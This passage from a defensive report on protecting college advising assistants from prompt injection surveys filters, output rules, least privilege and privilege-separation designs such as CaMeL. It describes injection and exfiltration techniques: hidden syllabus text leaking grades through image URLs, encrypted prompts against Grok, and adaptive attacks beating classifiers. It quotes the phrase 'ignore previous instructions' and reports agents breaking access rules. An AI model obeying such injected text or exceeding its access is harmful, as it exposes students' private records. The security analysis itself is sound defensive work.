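Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* rejected several requests, but the agent then tried another approach, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A refusal is effective only if the software also blocks other ways of doing the same thing.

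Approval also covers only the steps where the software asks for it. An assistant that asked before every lookup would be tedious to use, so the advisor in the example isn't asked when the assistant fetches the other students' grades. The advisor also isn't asked when the chat window loads the image that leaks them.

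## Filtering what goes in and what comes out

A filter is software that checks text before it reaches the model, or checks the model's output before the chat window displays it or another program acts on it. Unlike an approval prompt, which protects students only if somebody reads it, a filter doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Much of its appeal is that a college or vendor can usually add one without changing the model.

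Microsoft (2025) divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Input filters mostly have to judge meaning, such as whether a sentence in a syllabus is an instruction to the assistant, and software can only estimate that. Output filters can often apply a simple rule, such as checking whether an answer contains an image from an outside server, but the guarantee covers only what the rule checks for.

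### Pattern rules and classifiers

The cheapest input filter searches for wording patterns that are common in attacks. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (May 2026), Maiorano tested a programming tutor with a filter of 30 such patterns. One matches any text containing "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" in that order.

A pattern rule always treats the same text the same way, but it can still be wrong, because wording is only a clue to intent. A chemistry instructor might well write "Ignore the previous instructions for Lab 3", and this pattern would flag the syllabus. An attacker can evade the pattern by using other words or another language. The tutor's full set of filters missed 25.1% of attacks in English and 73.5% in Portuguese, even though some of the patterns were written for Portuguese. A college that accepts international transfer students gets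 documents in many languages besides these two.

A classifier trained on examples of attacks and harmless text scores each new text, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier that a college can run on its own computers. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial service that the company updates as new attack techniques appear. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, can instead use a full language model to judge each message. Maiorano's test used GPT-4.1 for this.

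### What the filters would do in a term

Maiorano ran the same 480 messages, 369 attacks and 111 harmless, through each filter. His own pipeline combined the patterns with format checks and delimiters. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to a hypothetical academic term in which an assistant receives 100,000 messages, 100 of them hostile.

| Filter | Attacks let through | Harmless messages blocked | Average delay | Harmless messages blocked in the term | Attacks missed in the term |
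|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms | 0 | 70 |
| Maiorano's pipeline | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms | 0 | 46 |
| Prompt Guard | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms | 3,600 | 38 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0% | 16.22% | 1.5 s | 16,200 | 0 |

Harmless messages outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1 in this term, so even a low false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. About one in 60 of the messages that Prompt Guard blocked would be an attack, and a staff member would need 61 hours to spend a minute checking each blocked message. With NeMo Guardrails, about one in 160 blocked messages would be an attack, and one in six student questions would go unanswered, perhaps including some sent on the last day to drop a course.

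Maiorano's additional tests weaken his case for his own pipeline over NeMo, which he considers unsuitable for tutoring. He prefers the pipeline because it blocked no harmless messages. With a slightly higher threshold, Prompt Guard also blocked none and let through 40.65% of attacks, fewer than the pipeline did. NeMo's "permissive" setting blocked none and let through only 2.44%, or about two attacks in the invented term. It's slow, and at the $12.50 per thousand messages that Maiorano calculated for NeMo, the term would cost $1,250, but many colleges would probably accept that.

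The pipeline had no false positives, but it was tested on only 111 harmless messages. By Maiorano's calculation, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.67%. At that rate, it would block about 2,700 harmless messages in the term. The same uncertainty applies to the other settings with no false positives. Maiorano also found the better settings by trying several on the same messages, so they may do worse on new ones.

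All the messages were synthetic. A language model helped write them, and the author reviewed them. The study assumed the attacker was a student trying to get complete solutions to programming exercises. It excluded indirect injection, reasoning that tutors mostly handle students' own questions and search trusted course materials. That reasoning doesn't fit an assistant that reads uploads and email. Small classifiers usually have to check a long document in pieces, and each piece can cause a false alarm. If a syllabus had 20 pieces and each had an independent 3.6% chance of a false alarm, the filter would flag 52% of harmless syllabuses. The real figure could be much lower, since pieces of one document resemble each other, but a college should measure it before relying on the rate for short questions.

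An attack that gets past a filter may still fail. Maiorano forwarded the 171 attacks that his pipeline missed. The model provider's own filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. This reflects well on the tutor, but it also suggests that the attacks were fairly weak. The study doesn't show whether any of the 198 attacks that the pipeline blocked would have worked without it.

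### Marking the untrusted text

The software can mark a document instead of blocking it, so that the model is less likely to mistake it for instructions. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, has three versions. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the document, and the operator instructions tell the model not to obey anything in between. The markers are random, so an attacker can't easily forge the closing one. Datamarking places a special character throughout the document, for instance between every two words. Encoding converts the whole document into a form such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can read the encoded text, which looks nothing like the advisor's request.

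A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document. The advisor's assistant would receive "summarise this syllabus", the syllabus, and then "summarise this syllabus" again.

Marking costs little and doesn't block any harmless documents, but whether the model obeys the hidden lines still depends on its training.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

Developers often test a filter on a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who did this. In one method, a language model suggested variations on an attack, and the software kept the most promising ones and repeated the process.

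Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had kept the attack success rate as low as 1% against the test's standard attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive attack also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four classifiers, including Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

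These conditions favoured the attacker, who saw the classifier's score after every attempt. A student using an advising assistant wouldn't see that score, but Prompt Guard is free to download, so the student could practise against a private copy. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people also produced 123 successful injections against classifiers under the strictest conditions, when they had little feedback.

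Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office rules, such as a policy that every calendar change requires an extra step. A classifier strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of real administrative email. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. If the hidden text in the syllabus includes a rule that transfer reviews require a grade list, a classifier cannot check whether the registrar made that rule.

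MELON, a more sophisticated detector in the same study, runs the model twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the same material. If the model makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request probably didn't cause it, so MELON flags an injection. The adaptive attack still succeeded 76% of the time. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked, because the attacker could inject an instruction to behave normally when the task was a summary.

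Nasr and colleagues still see some value in classifiers, because they're easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, which could be most of the attacks on a campus. A classifier will probably stop a student who copies a well-known attack from a website, but it may miss the same attack if the student spends a weekend rewriting it.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues measured how long defences last. They put three secrets, such as a database access code, in a chatbot's operator instructions. An automated attacker then sent ten messages per round and learned from the replies. They counted a defence as broken when the leak was nearly complete.

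| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input filter (patterns and a classifier) | 39 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by source | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |

None of these defences had broken after 25 rounds, or 250 attacks. Leaks then rose from almost nothing to almost everything in a single round, so a college that tested a filter for an afternoon could easily conclude, wrongly, that it worked. Combining the defences helped more than the separate results suggest. With all of them in place, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and none of those leaks contained a secret.

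The test used direct injection against Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, with its safety filters off. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing. The result applies most directly to vendors that put passwords or access codes in an assistant's operator instructions. Deep and colleagues advise against doing that at all.

An attacker can also give the model text that the filter can't read. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) described an attack on xAI's assistant Grok by Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa. The attack used encrypted instructions on a web page, where a filter found only meaningless characters. Grok decrypted the instructions while summarising the page, followed them, and sent personal data to the attacker. xAI had known about the flaw since June, and Grok was still leaking data when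 the report appeared in August.

The attack works because the model can decode, translate and run calculations on what it reads, while a filter usually checks the text as written. A filter with all the same abilities would cost about as much to run as the model, and an attacker might be able to manipulate it too.

The software could filter out hidden text without judging its meaning by turning each page of the syllabus into an image and extracting only the visible characters. This would probably remove the transfer student's tiny white letters and defeat altered fonts. It wouldn't catch an instruction in ordinary black type on page 14, where a busy advisor is unlikely to read it.

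### Rules for what comes out

An output rule can stop an attack without detecting it by blocking something the attacker depends on, such as an image loading. The table lists the main rules and their gaps.

| Control | What it enforces | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for student identifiers | No answer contains a listed student number or name | Data in another form |
| Fixed answer format | Answers contain only the expected fields and values | False answers, and anything that fits in a free-text field |
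| No remote images | The chat window doesn't load images from outside | Links, other kinds of content, and tools |
| Approved addresses | Requests go only to listed sites | Data that a listed site passes on |
| Known public addresses | The assistant opens only exact addresses already on the public web | Small amounts of data |
| Restricted network traffic | A server contacts only listed destinations | Data sent through a permitted service or from another company's server |

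### Scanning for student numbers

Deep and colleagues got their best result from an output filter that blocked any answer containing text copied from the operator instructions. They recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They argue that this is easier than filtering input because there are endless ways to word an attack but only a short list of secrets to look for.

Deep and colleagues' scoring, like the filter itself, looked only for exact copies of the secrets. If the chatbot had spelled out a password one letter at a time, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak. They acknowledge that both checks miss encoded or reworded secrets. The test therefore shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but not that it prevents other kinds of leaks.

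The same applies to student records. In the syllabus case, the image address ended in "4417302-C-minus". A scanner with a list of the college's student numbers would recognise the first part and block the answer. But the hidden text could have included an instruction to replace each digit with a letter, and the scanner would then have found nothing. Language models can transform data in too many ways for anyone to list. A second AI model could look for disguised data, but its judgement would again be an estimate.

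The scanner also needs to cover tool calls as well as the chat window. When an assistant sends data by opening a web address itself, its written answer can look normal. Crosley points out in *Silent Egress* that checks on the visible answer miss this, and describes attackers splitting data between several requests so that no single request contains much.

Advisors need to see student numbers and grades, so a college can't block all of them from the assistant's answers. It could allow only those that belong to the student whose file is open. That rule would catch many accidental disclosures and careless attacks, but a determined attacker could disguise the data to get past the filter.

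### Restricting the form of the answer

Maiorano's tutor can produce programming exercises only as four named fields, and the software rejects anything with a missing or extra field. A similar restriction would suit some advising questions. If the only possible answers to "Does this course meet the requirement?" are "yes", "no" and "ask an advisor", one answer can carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, which isn't enough to reveal even one letter grade.

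The answer could still be wrong, because injected text might change a "no" to a "yes". The method also doesn't suit every task. A syllabus summary needs at least one free-text field, which could contain a web address or another student's grades.

### Images, links and previews

A chat window that never loads outside images prevents the leak in the syllabus case, whatever the hidden text causes the model to write. The advisor would see an odd piece of text at the end of the summary, and the student number and grade would stay in the chat. Checkmarx, a security company, quotes Google as saying that Gemini's software identifies external image addresses and doesn't display the images.

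An advising assistant can easily do without pictures from other websites, since students rarely need them. The software should also block outside fonts, backgrounds and embedded pages. Links are harder to remove because students need them to reach forms and deadlines. The software could display only links to the college's own pages, or show each link's full address so that users can see where it leads.

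The rule has to hold in every app that displays the assistant's answers. Slack, Telegram and other messaging apps often preview links in messages, and PromptArmor notes that fetching a preview makes the same kind of request as clicking the link. Data can therefore leave as soon as the assistant replies. Willison (2024) relayed a fix for Slack, where the software that posts a message can turn previews off. A college that offers its assistant through several apps would need to check each one.

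### Approved addresses

An approved-address list allows requests only to named websites, but an approved site may pass the data on. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as an example. A link can start at a trusted site that immediately forwards the visitor to another one, so checking only the first address isn't enough. Teams and Bing left a similar gap in Microsoft's lists, and in ForcedLeak the approved domain had expired.

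A gap in a rule lets through every attack that uses it, whereas a classifier misses some attacks more or less unpredictably. But a developer who learns of the gap can close it completely. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that it addresses both the specific problem reported and the general class it belongs to, including variants. The later leaks through Bing suggest that finding all the variants is difficult even for Microsoft.

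OpenAI also found that a strict list causes so many warnings that people learn to click through them. For ChatGPT, it instead uses software with no access to users' conversations to collect addresses from the public web, much as a search engine does. ChatGPT can automatically open an address only if that exact address is already in the collection. An address containing a student's number and grade won't be there, because the attack has only just created it. When an address is missing, ChatGPT tries another site or shows the user a warning.

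This rule closes the main route, but data can still leak through the choice of address. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* explains that an attacker could publish 36 ordinary pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for them to enter the collection. Injected text could then make the assistant spell out data by opening the matching pages in sequence. This is slow, and requests may arrive in the wrong order. Refusing to open the same address twice in a conversation would make it harder. But some student data is short enough to leak in a single request. With one page for each possible grade, opening one of them would reveal a particular student's chemistry grade.

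Embrace The Red still calls the rule a significant improvement, but also questions whether every product applies it. OpenAI had left an earlier version of the check out of its Mac and iPhone apps. An advising assistant rarely needs the whole web, so a college could make the rule stricter than OpenAI can. It could allow only the exact pages already in the assistant's document store and block forwarding.

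### Network traffic

The outermost control limits which destinations a server can contact. A server that runs an advising assistant might need to reach only the model provider, the student information system and the college's document store. If the restriction works, it stops data from reaching any other server, even if the attacker has found a type of content the developers forgot to block.

Restricting where an assistant can send data doesn't always work. One of the ReLeak attacks got data out of Copilot's sandbox despite such a restriction. A college also can't restrict traffic on a vendor's servers, which is where the ShadowLeak request came from. A college that buys its assistant as an online service therefore has to ask the vendor which destinations those servers can reach, and preferably get the answer into the contract.

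Data can also leak through permitted services. The fictional advisor's assistant can send email, and the college can't block its own mail system. The college could restrict the assistant to college addresses, which would stop the message to an outside address. But the transfer student will also have a college address once admitted, and the assistant could still send data there.

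## Limiting which records the assistant can read

An attacker can steal only the records that the assistant can fetch. A college that can't block every injection or every route for leaking data can still reduce the loss by applying least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access the current task needs.

### Whose permissions the assistant uses

An assistant can connect to student records through a service account, which belongs to the software rather than a person. Everyone who uses the assistant then gets the same access. Glean, a company that sells AI agents for the workplace, warns that such accounts often have high privileges. Glean's software keeps the account's credentials out of the model's context, so an injection can't reveal them. But an attacker doesn't need the credentials if the assistant will use them on the attacker's behalf.

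The alternative is delegated permission, in which the assistant acts with the rights of the signed-in user. The college's login system gives the assistant's software a token, a temporary digital pass that identifies the user. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a standard way to exchange this token for one that also records that another party is acting on the user's behalf. The student information system can then apply the user's normal permissions and log that the request came through the assistant. According to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agentforce for Employees*, the company's employee agents work under the login of the person they help, so a manager and a junior colleague see different data through the same agent.

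The table shows the difference for an invented college with 20,000 students, where each advisor is responsible for 300.

| Assistant's access | What a successful injection can read | Students affected |
|---|---|---|
| Service account that can read everything | Every student's record | 20,000 |
| An advisor's permissions | The advisor's caseload | 300 |
| An advisor's permissions, limited to the open file | One student's record | 1 |
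| A student's permissions | That student's own record | 1 |

A powerful service account is as dangerous behind a student chatbot as behind a staff assistant, because one successful direct injection could expose everyone's grades. The figure of 300 holds only if the college restricts advisors to their own students. If advisors can open any record to cover for absent colleagues, delegated permission does little to protect the other 19,700.

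A college may also give students an advisor's access by accident. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lets builders connect an agent to other systems with their own login. Microsoft warns that users may then retrieve information that only the builder's account is allowed to see. If an advisor built a helper for new students this way, every student who chatted with it would be using the advisor's access. Administrators can turn the option off, but it is on by default.

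Turning it off means every lookup needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or start by themselves stop working. An agent that sorts incoming transcripts overnight needs its own account. The college can still limit that account, for example by letting it read uploaded files and add them to a review queue, but not look up grades. Salesforce recommends basing an agent's permissions, down to individual fields, on what the agent needs instead of what a human user needs.

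### When a student asks for a classmate's grades

Suppose a student types a classmate's student number and asks for their grades. The operator instructions tell the model to discuss only the signed-in student's record, but the lookup tool accepts any student number and connects through a service account. The classmate's privacy then depends on the model refusing every version of the request the student tries.

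The security company Tenable tested a similar design by building a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and giving it invented customer records. The agent had explicit rules to verify a customer's identity before sharing anything, according to SecurityBrief UK. Tenable asked for reservations 23 to 25 and received credit card information for each. Despite its name, the "get item" tool did not limit the agent to one booking, because the agent ran it several times.

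A tool for students is safer if it has no student number field. The model can request only "grades for the current user", and the software fills in the number from the login. An advisor's tool does need a student number, so the database or the tool must check on every request whether that student is on the advisor's list. Nothing typed in the chat can change the result of that check. The college can still put the rule in the operator instructions so that the model explains why it can't help instead of showing an error.

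### Database queries written by the model

Some assistants let the model write its own SQL queries, so staff can ask questions that nobody planned for, such as how many chemistry majors have a registration hold. But without a fixed tool to limit its requests, the model can request anything its database account can read.

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow access rules when writing queries. Each model received a question, a description of the database, and a list of the columns and operations that the user's role allowed. Even with no attacker, GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three datasets and 17.8% on the hardest.

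In some violations, the model should have refused but wrote a harmless query that used only permitted columns. On the middle dataset, about a third of the violations by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, involved real columns that were forbidden. Fei and colleagues also tried leaving forbidden columns out of the database description. This helped four other models, but GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%. It used real forbidden columns about twice as often, presumably because it could guess names such as "gpa".

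Having another model check the query doesn't solve the problem either. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four older models. In the best set-up, the checker missed between 5% and 16% of the queries it should have refused. Longer and more complex rules made every system less reliable, so these systems may be less reliable at colleges with many departments and exceptions.

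Fei and colleagues argue that the database should enforce the access rules. Many databases offer row-level security, which determines which rows of a table each account can read. If an advisor's account can read the records of 300 students, even a query for the whole college returns only those 300.

Row-level security works only if it applies to the assistant's account. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the company General Analysis that used Supabase, a database service. A developer's coding assistant, whose account bypassed row-level security, read support tickets written by customers. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that instructions in an attacker's ticket could make the assistant copy private data into a field the attacker could see.

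People can also work out a forbidden value from permitted ones. Fei and colleagues give the example of estimating someone's salary from their hourly wage and hours worked. Similarly, an assistant barred from reading grade point averages could calculate one from course grades and credits. A college that wants to protect the average has to restrict the grades too.

### Search indexes shared between users

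Retrieval needs its own access checks because indexing advising notes copies passages into a new store, which may not keep the original notes' permissions. If all users share an index without such checks, a student's question about probation could retrieve an advisor's note about someone else.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to prevent this. One is to tag each passage with the people allowed to see it, and search only the passages tagged for the person asking. This method is fragile when permissions change often, because the college has to update every affected passage. If a student switches advisors, for example, every passage from the student's notes needs a new tag.

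A college can also keep a separate index for each group of users. This gives the strongest isolation but uses more storage. With one index per role, the software stores a passage ten times if ten roles share it, as *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out.

The easiest method is to search everything and remove forbidden passages before the model sees them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes this as insufficient on its own, because nothing else keeps those passages from the model if the filter fails.

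Fixed rules seem to work better here than AI judgement. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, cites a test in which row-level security reduced leaks between customers sharing a database from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. It also describes an AI filter that scored 0.89 out of a perfect 1, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

These checks can stop a student from retrieving an advisor's notes, but *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that they can't stop an injection in a document the user is allowed to read. The advisor is allowed to read the transfer student's syllabus, so the syllabus would pass every check.

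### Why an advisor's own permissions are too broad

Delegated permission doesn't prevent the theft in the syllabus case, because the advisor has a right to see every grade the assistant requests. But the assistant didn't need any grades to summarise a syllabus. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the current task doesn't require. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a safer design, in which the assistant gets a temporary identity for each task. When the advisor clicks "summarise" on the transfer student's file, the software would issue a pass that covers only that file and expires after a few minutes. The hidden text could still make the model ask for other advisees' grades, but the request would fail. If the advisor wanted a full credit review, the pass could also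 cover the transfer student's own record, which that student can already see.

The software has to set this limit before the model reads the syllabus. If the model could choose its own permissions after reading it, hidden text in the syllabus could lead it to request more. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that sets the limit for a whole task using only trusted input, such as the advisor's click. CapScope then checks every tool call against permissions stored outside the model's context.

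Even without an attacker, models don't reliably choose the least powerful tool. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of 11 AI agents in which six chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. They propose starting each agent with very little access and letting it request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Extra access would expire automatically and draw on a budget, using more of it in a session that already combined risky elements, such as private data and untrusted text. They haven't tested the design.

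An expired pass doesn't erase what the model has already read. Suppose the advisor asks about a struggling student at ten o'clock, then opens the syllabus in the same conversation at half past. The student's grades are still in the context, so the hidden text can make the model leak them without a new lookup. Parkinson and colleagues' design therefore keeps a session's restrictions in place until the software discards the context. The simplest way for a college to do this is to start a new conversation for each student and save no memory between conversations.

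The assistant can also limit which records it reads according to who else is involved. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a Microsoft team, gives the example of an outsider who emails an employee to suggest a meeting. The email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose the matching date. When the employee asks for a draft reply, the assistant suggests 7 May because the revenue is $7 million. The employee has no reason to be suspicious and sends the reply. In advising, a proposed meeting at 3:10 could reveal another student's grade point average of 3.1.

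Bhatt and colleagues recommend retrieving only what everyone involved is allowed to see. For a reply to the transfer student, this would exclude other students' grades, so the assistant would have none to encode. But it would also exclude the advisor's private notes and the college's internal credit guidelines, unless the advisor agreed to include them. Microsoft applies the principle in a product for training models on company data, but Bhatt and colleagues report no test of it in an email assistant. David C relays a similar rule, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges.

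Some advising tasks need hundreds of records, such as finding which advisees haven't registered. A tool for that task could return only names and registration status. The software could also limit how many students' grades the assistant can fetch in one session. With a limit of five, an attack that would have exposed 300 students' grades would expose only five students' grades. However, an advisor who legitimately needs to compare more would have to do it another way.

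### Sending less of each record

Even when the assistant needs only one student's record, it rarely needs all of it. Data minimisation means using only the information the task requires. This matters for injection because an attacker can steal data that is already in the context without getting the assistant to look anything up. The portal assistant that Poag and Vega described loads a student's details at login, before the student asks anything.

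Chris Whiteley, a senior director of software engineering whom AllHere had laid off, made a similar complaint about "Ed", a $6 million chatbot that the company built for the Los Angeles school district. *Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports his allegation that Ed put students' personal information into every prompt, even when it was irrelevant. Whiteley shared source code with Keierleber, who wrote that even the message "Hello" brought up a student's grades and progress toward graduation. Whiteley also said that if a mother of ten asked about one son's timetable, Ed processed data about all ten children (Keierleber, *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data*, 2024).

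EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024) quotes the district's defense that it had "closely reviewed the platform" for compliance with privacy laws and its own policies. The district's inspector general opened an inquiry in July 2024, and AllHere filed for bankruptcy that September, according to Education Week (2026). Whiteley warned that the design exposed students to hacking, but he didn't allege that anyone had used prompt injection to steal data from Ed.

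In a 2026 Brandeis University study, *Minimizing Data Exposure in Higher Education LLM Applications*, Dong and Liebowitz measured how much data exposure an advising assistant could avoid. They generated 150 synthetic students in three groups of 50. Each record had seven fields: name, email address, student number, grade point average, credits earned, major and year. They asked the assistant two questions about each student: whether the student would graduate within four years, and whether a change of major was worth considering.

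In one version, the software sent the full record with each question. In the other, the model received only the question and had seven tools, each of which fetched one field. The researchers scored each exchange by the fields that reached the company running the model:

score = 3 × identifiers + 2 × academic measures + 1 × general attributes

The name, email address and student number counted as identifiers, worth 3 points each. The grade point average and credits counted as academic measures, worth 2 each, and the major and year as general attributes, worth 1 each. A full record therefore scored 15, or 30 for a student's two questions. With separate tools, the score fell to about 10 per student, and the model never fetched an identifier.

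The answers also got worse, with their average quality falling from about 5.0 to 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores for answers about changing major fell only from 5.0 to 4.2, but scores for answers about graduating on time fell from 5.0 to 2.1. Dong and Liebowitz think the model sometimes answered without fetching all the information it needed, but they haven't yet confirmed this.

The college could probably get most of the privacy benefit without this loss of quality by automatically sending only the four fields that aren't identifiers. Identifiers account for 18 of the 30 points, so the score would be 12. Neither question requires a student's name or email address, and the model wouldn't have to select what to fetch. The study didn't test this version.

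It also didn't test any attacks. The score measures exposure to the model's provider, not what an attacker could steal. In the version with separate tools, an injected instruction could have led the model to use all seven, which would have brought the score back to 15. A college that wants to keep identifiers out of reach has to remove the tools that return them, because a model that doesn't use those tools in normal use may still do so after an injection.

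The quality scores are uncertain too. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote and graded all the answers, and no human advisor checked its grades. It had the full record when grading, so it may have marked down sensible answers that left out a detail. Newer models may be better at fetching the data they need. Real advising records contain many more than seven fields, including completed courses, so both the possible savings and the risk of missing something important are larger.

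Dong and Liebowitz suggest tools that return less precise information, such as a range for the grade point average or the statement "on track for graduation". The college's degree-audit software could determine this from the full record and send the model only the result. An injection could then leak whether one student was on track, but not the student's grades.

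## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Tighter permissions limit the data that hidden text can expose, but the same model still reads the transfer student's syllabus and decides which tools to call. Privilege separation splits those jobs, so the part of the system exposed to untrusted text can't reach sensitive data or tools. The idea comes from operating systems. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2003 design in which the parts of a program that dealt with outside users had no privileges and had to go through a trusted part for anything sensitive.

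In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI agents. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant built on current language models can meet this standard, but think one restricted to particular tasks can.

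### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes things between them. A request to summarise the syllabus would go like this:

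1. The controller gives the advisor's request to the privileged model, which asks for the file.
2. The controller fetches the file and stores its text under the name $VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display $VAR2, and the advisor reads the summary.

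The quarantined model may well follow the hidden text, but it doesn't have the other advisees' grades and can't look them up. If it ends the summary with an image address, the address will contain nothing worth stealing. The privileged model could look up the grades, but it never reads the instruction to do so.

A few kinds of answer can safely go back to the privileged model. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it along. Free text has to stay in a variable, because a summary could contain the injected instructions.

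Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Injected text could also persuade the user to copy data out by hand.

The design has another gap when an action depends on something in the untrusted text. Suppose the advisor asks the assistant to email a document to the address in the syllabus. The privileged model plans the right steps, but hidden text makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller sends the document there. Injected text can also change what a message says. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), it makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, which the system then sends as planned.

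### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL is a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models and adds a record of where every piece of data came from. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program line by line, then runs it. For the advisor's request, a simplified program would be:

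```
syllabus = read_file("syllabus.pdf")
summary  = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", syllabus)
show(summary)
```

No line looks up any grades. The hidden text can't add one, because the privileged model finished the program before anything read the file.

The labels become important when the advisor asks for more. Suppose the request is to summarise the syllabus, add the grades that the advisor's other students got in the college's next chemistry course, and email the result to the credit reviewer named in the file. The program now has a good reason to fetch grades and send email:

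```
syllabus = read_file("syllabus.pdf")
grades   = get_grades(my_advisees, "second chemistry course")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the reviewer's email address", syllabus)
report   = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these", syllabus, grades)
send_email(to=address, body=report)
```

The interpreter attaches two labels to each value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe them as the value's sources and its permitted readers. Parts of one item can have different labels. The description of a calendar event, for example, is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did. When the program combines values, the result keeps all their sources, and only someone allowed to read every part may read the whole. In this example the labels would be:

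| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| syllabus | Student's upload | Advisor, credit reviewer, transfer student |
| grades | Student information system | Advisor, credit reviewer |
| address | Student's upload | Advisor, credit reviewer, transfer student |
| report | Student's upload and student information system | Advisor, credit reviewer |

Before every tool call, the interpreter checks a policy that people wrote in advance. The one for email might be:

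```
allow send_email(to, body) only if
    "to" came from the advisor or the staff directory, and
    "to" belongs to a permitted reader of "body"
```

The hidden text makes the quarantined model return an address outside the college. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it finds that the address came from the student's upload and that the address's owner isn't allowed to read the report. It then blocks the call, or requires the advisor's approval if the college has chosen that option.

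CaMeL's check on who may read the data also blocks leaks that a rule allowing only college addresses would miss. It would not send other students' grades to the transfer student's own college address, because this student may not read them.

The chat window needs its own protection. In the longer program, the quarantined model has both the hidden text and the grades, so it could put the grades into an image address in the report. If the program displayed the report instead of emailing it, the email policy wouldn't apply. The software would have to check the display step as well, or refuse to load outside images. Willison's 2023 design already banned outside links and images wherever untrusted text might mix with private data.

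### How much work CaMeL still gets done

Most tests of these designs use the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four environments: a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Its 629 attack cases combine 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, with attackers' goals, such as emailing out a security code. After each run, software checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user's task or the attacker's goal was achieved. The 
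benchmark doesn't use a language model for scoring because an injection that fooled the assistant might fool the judge too.

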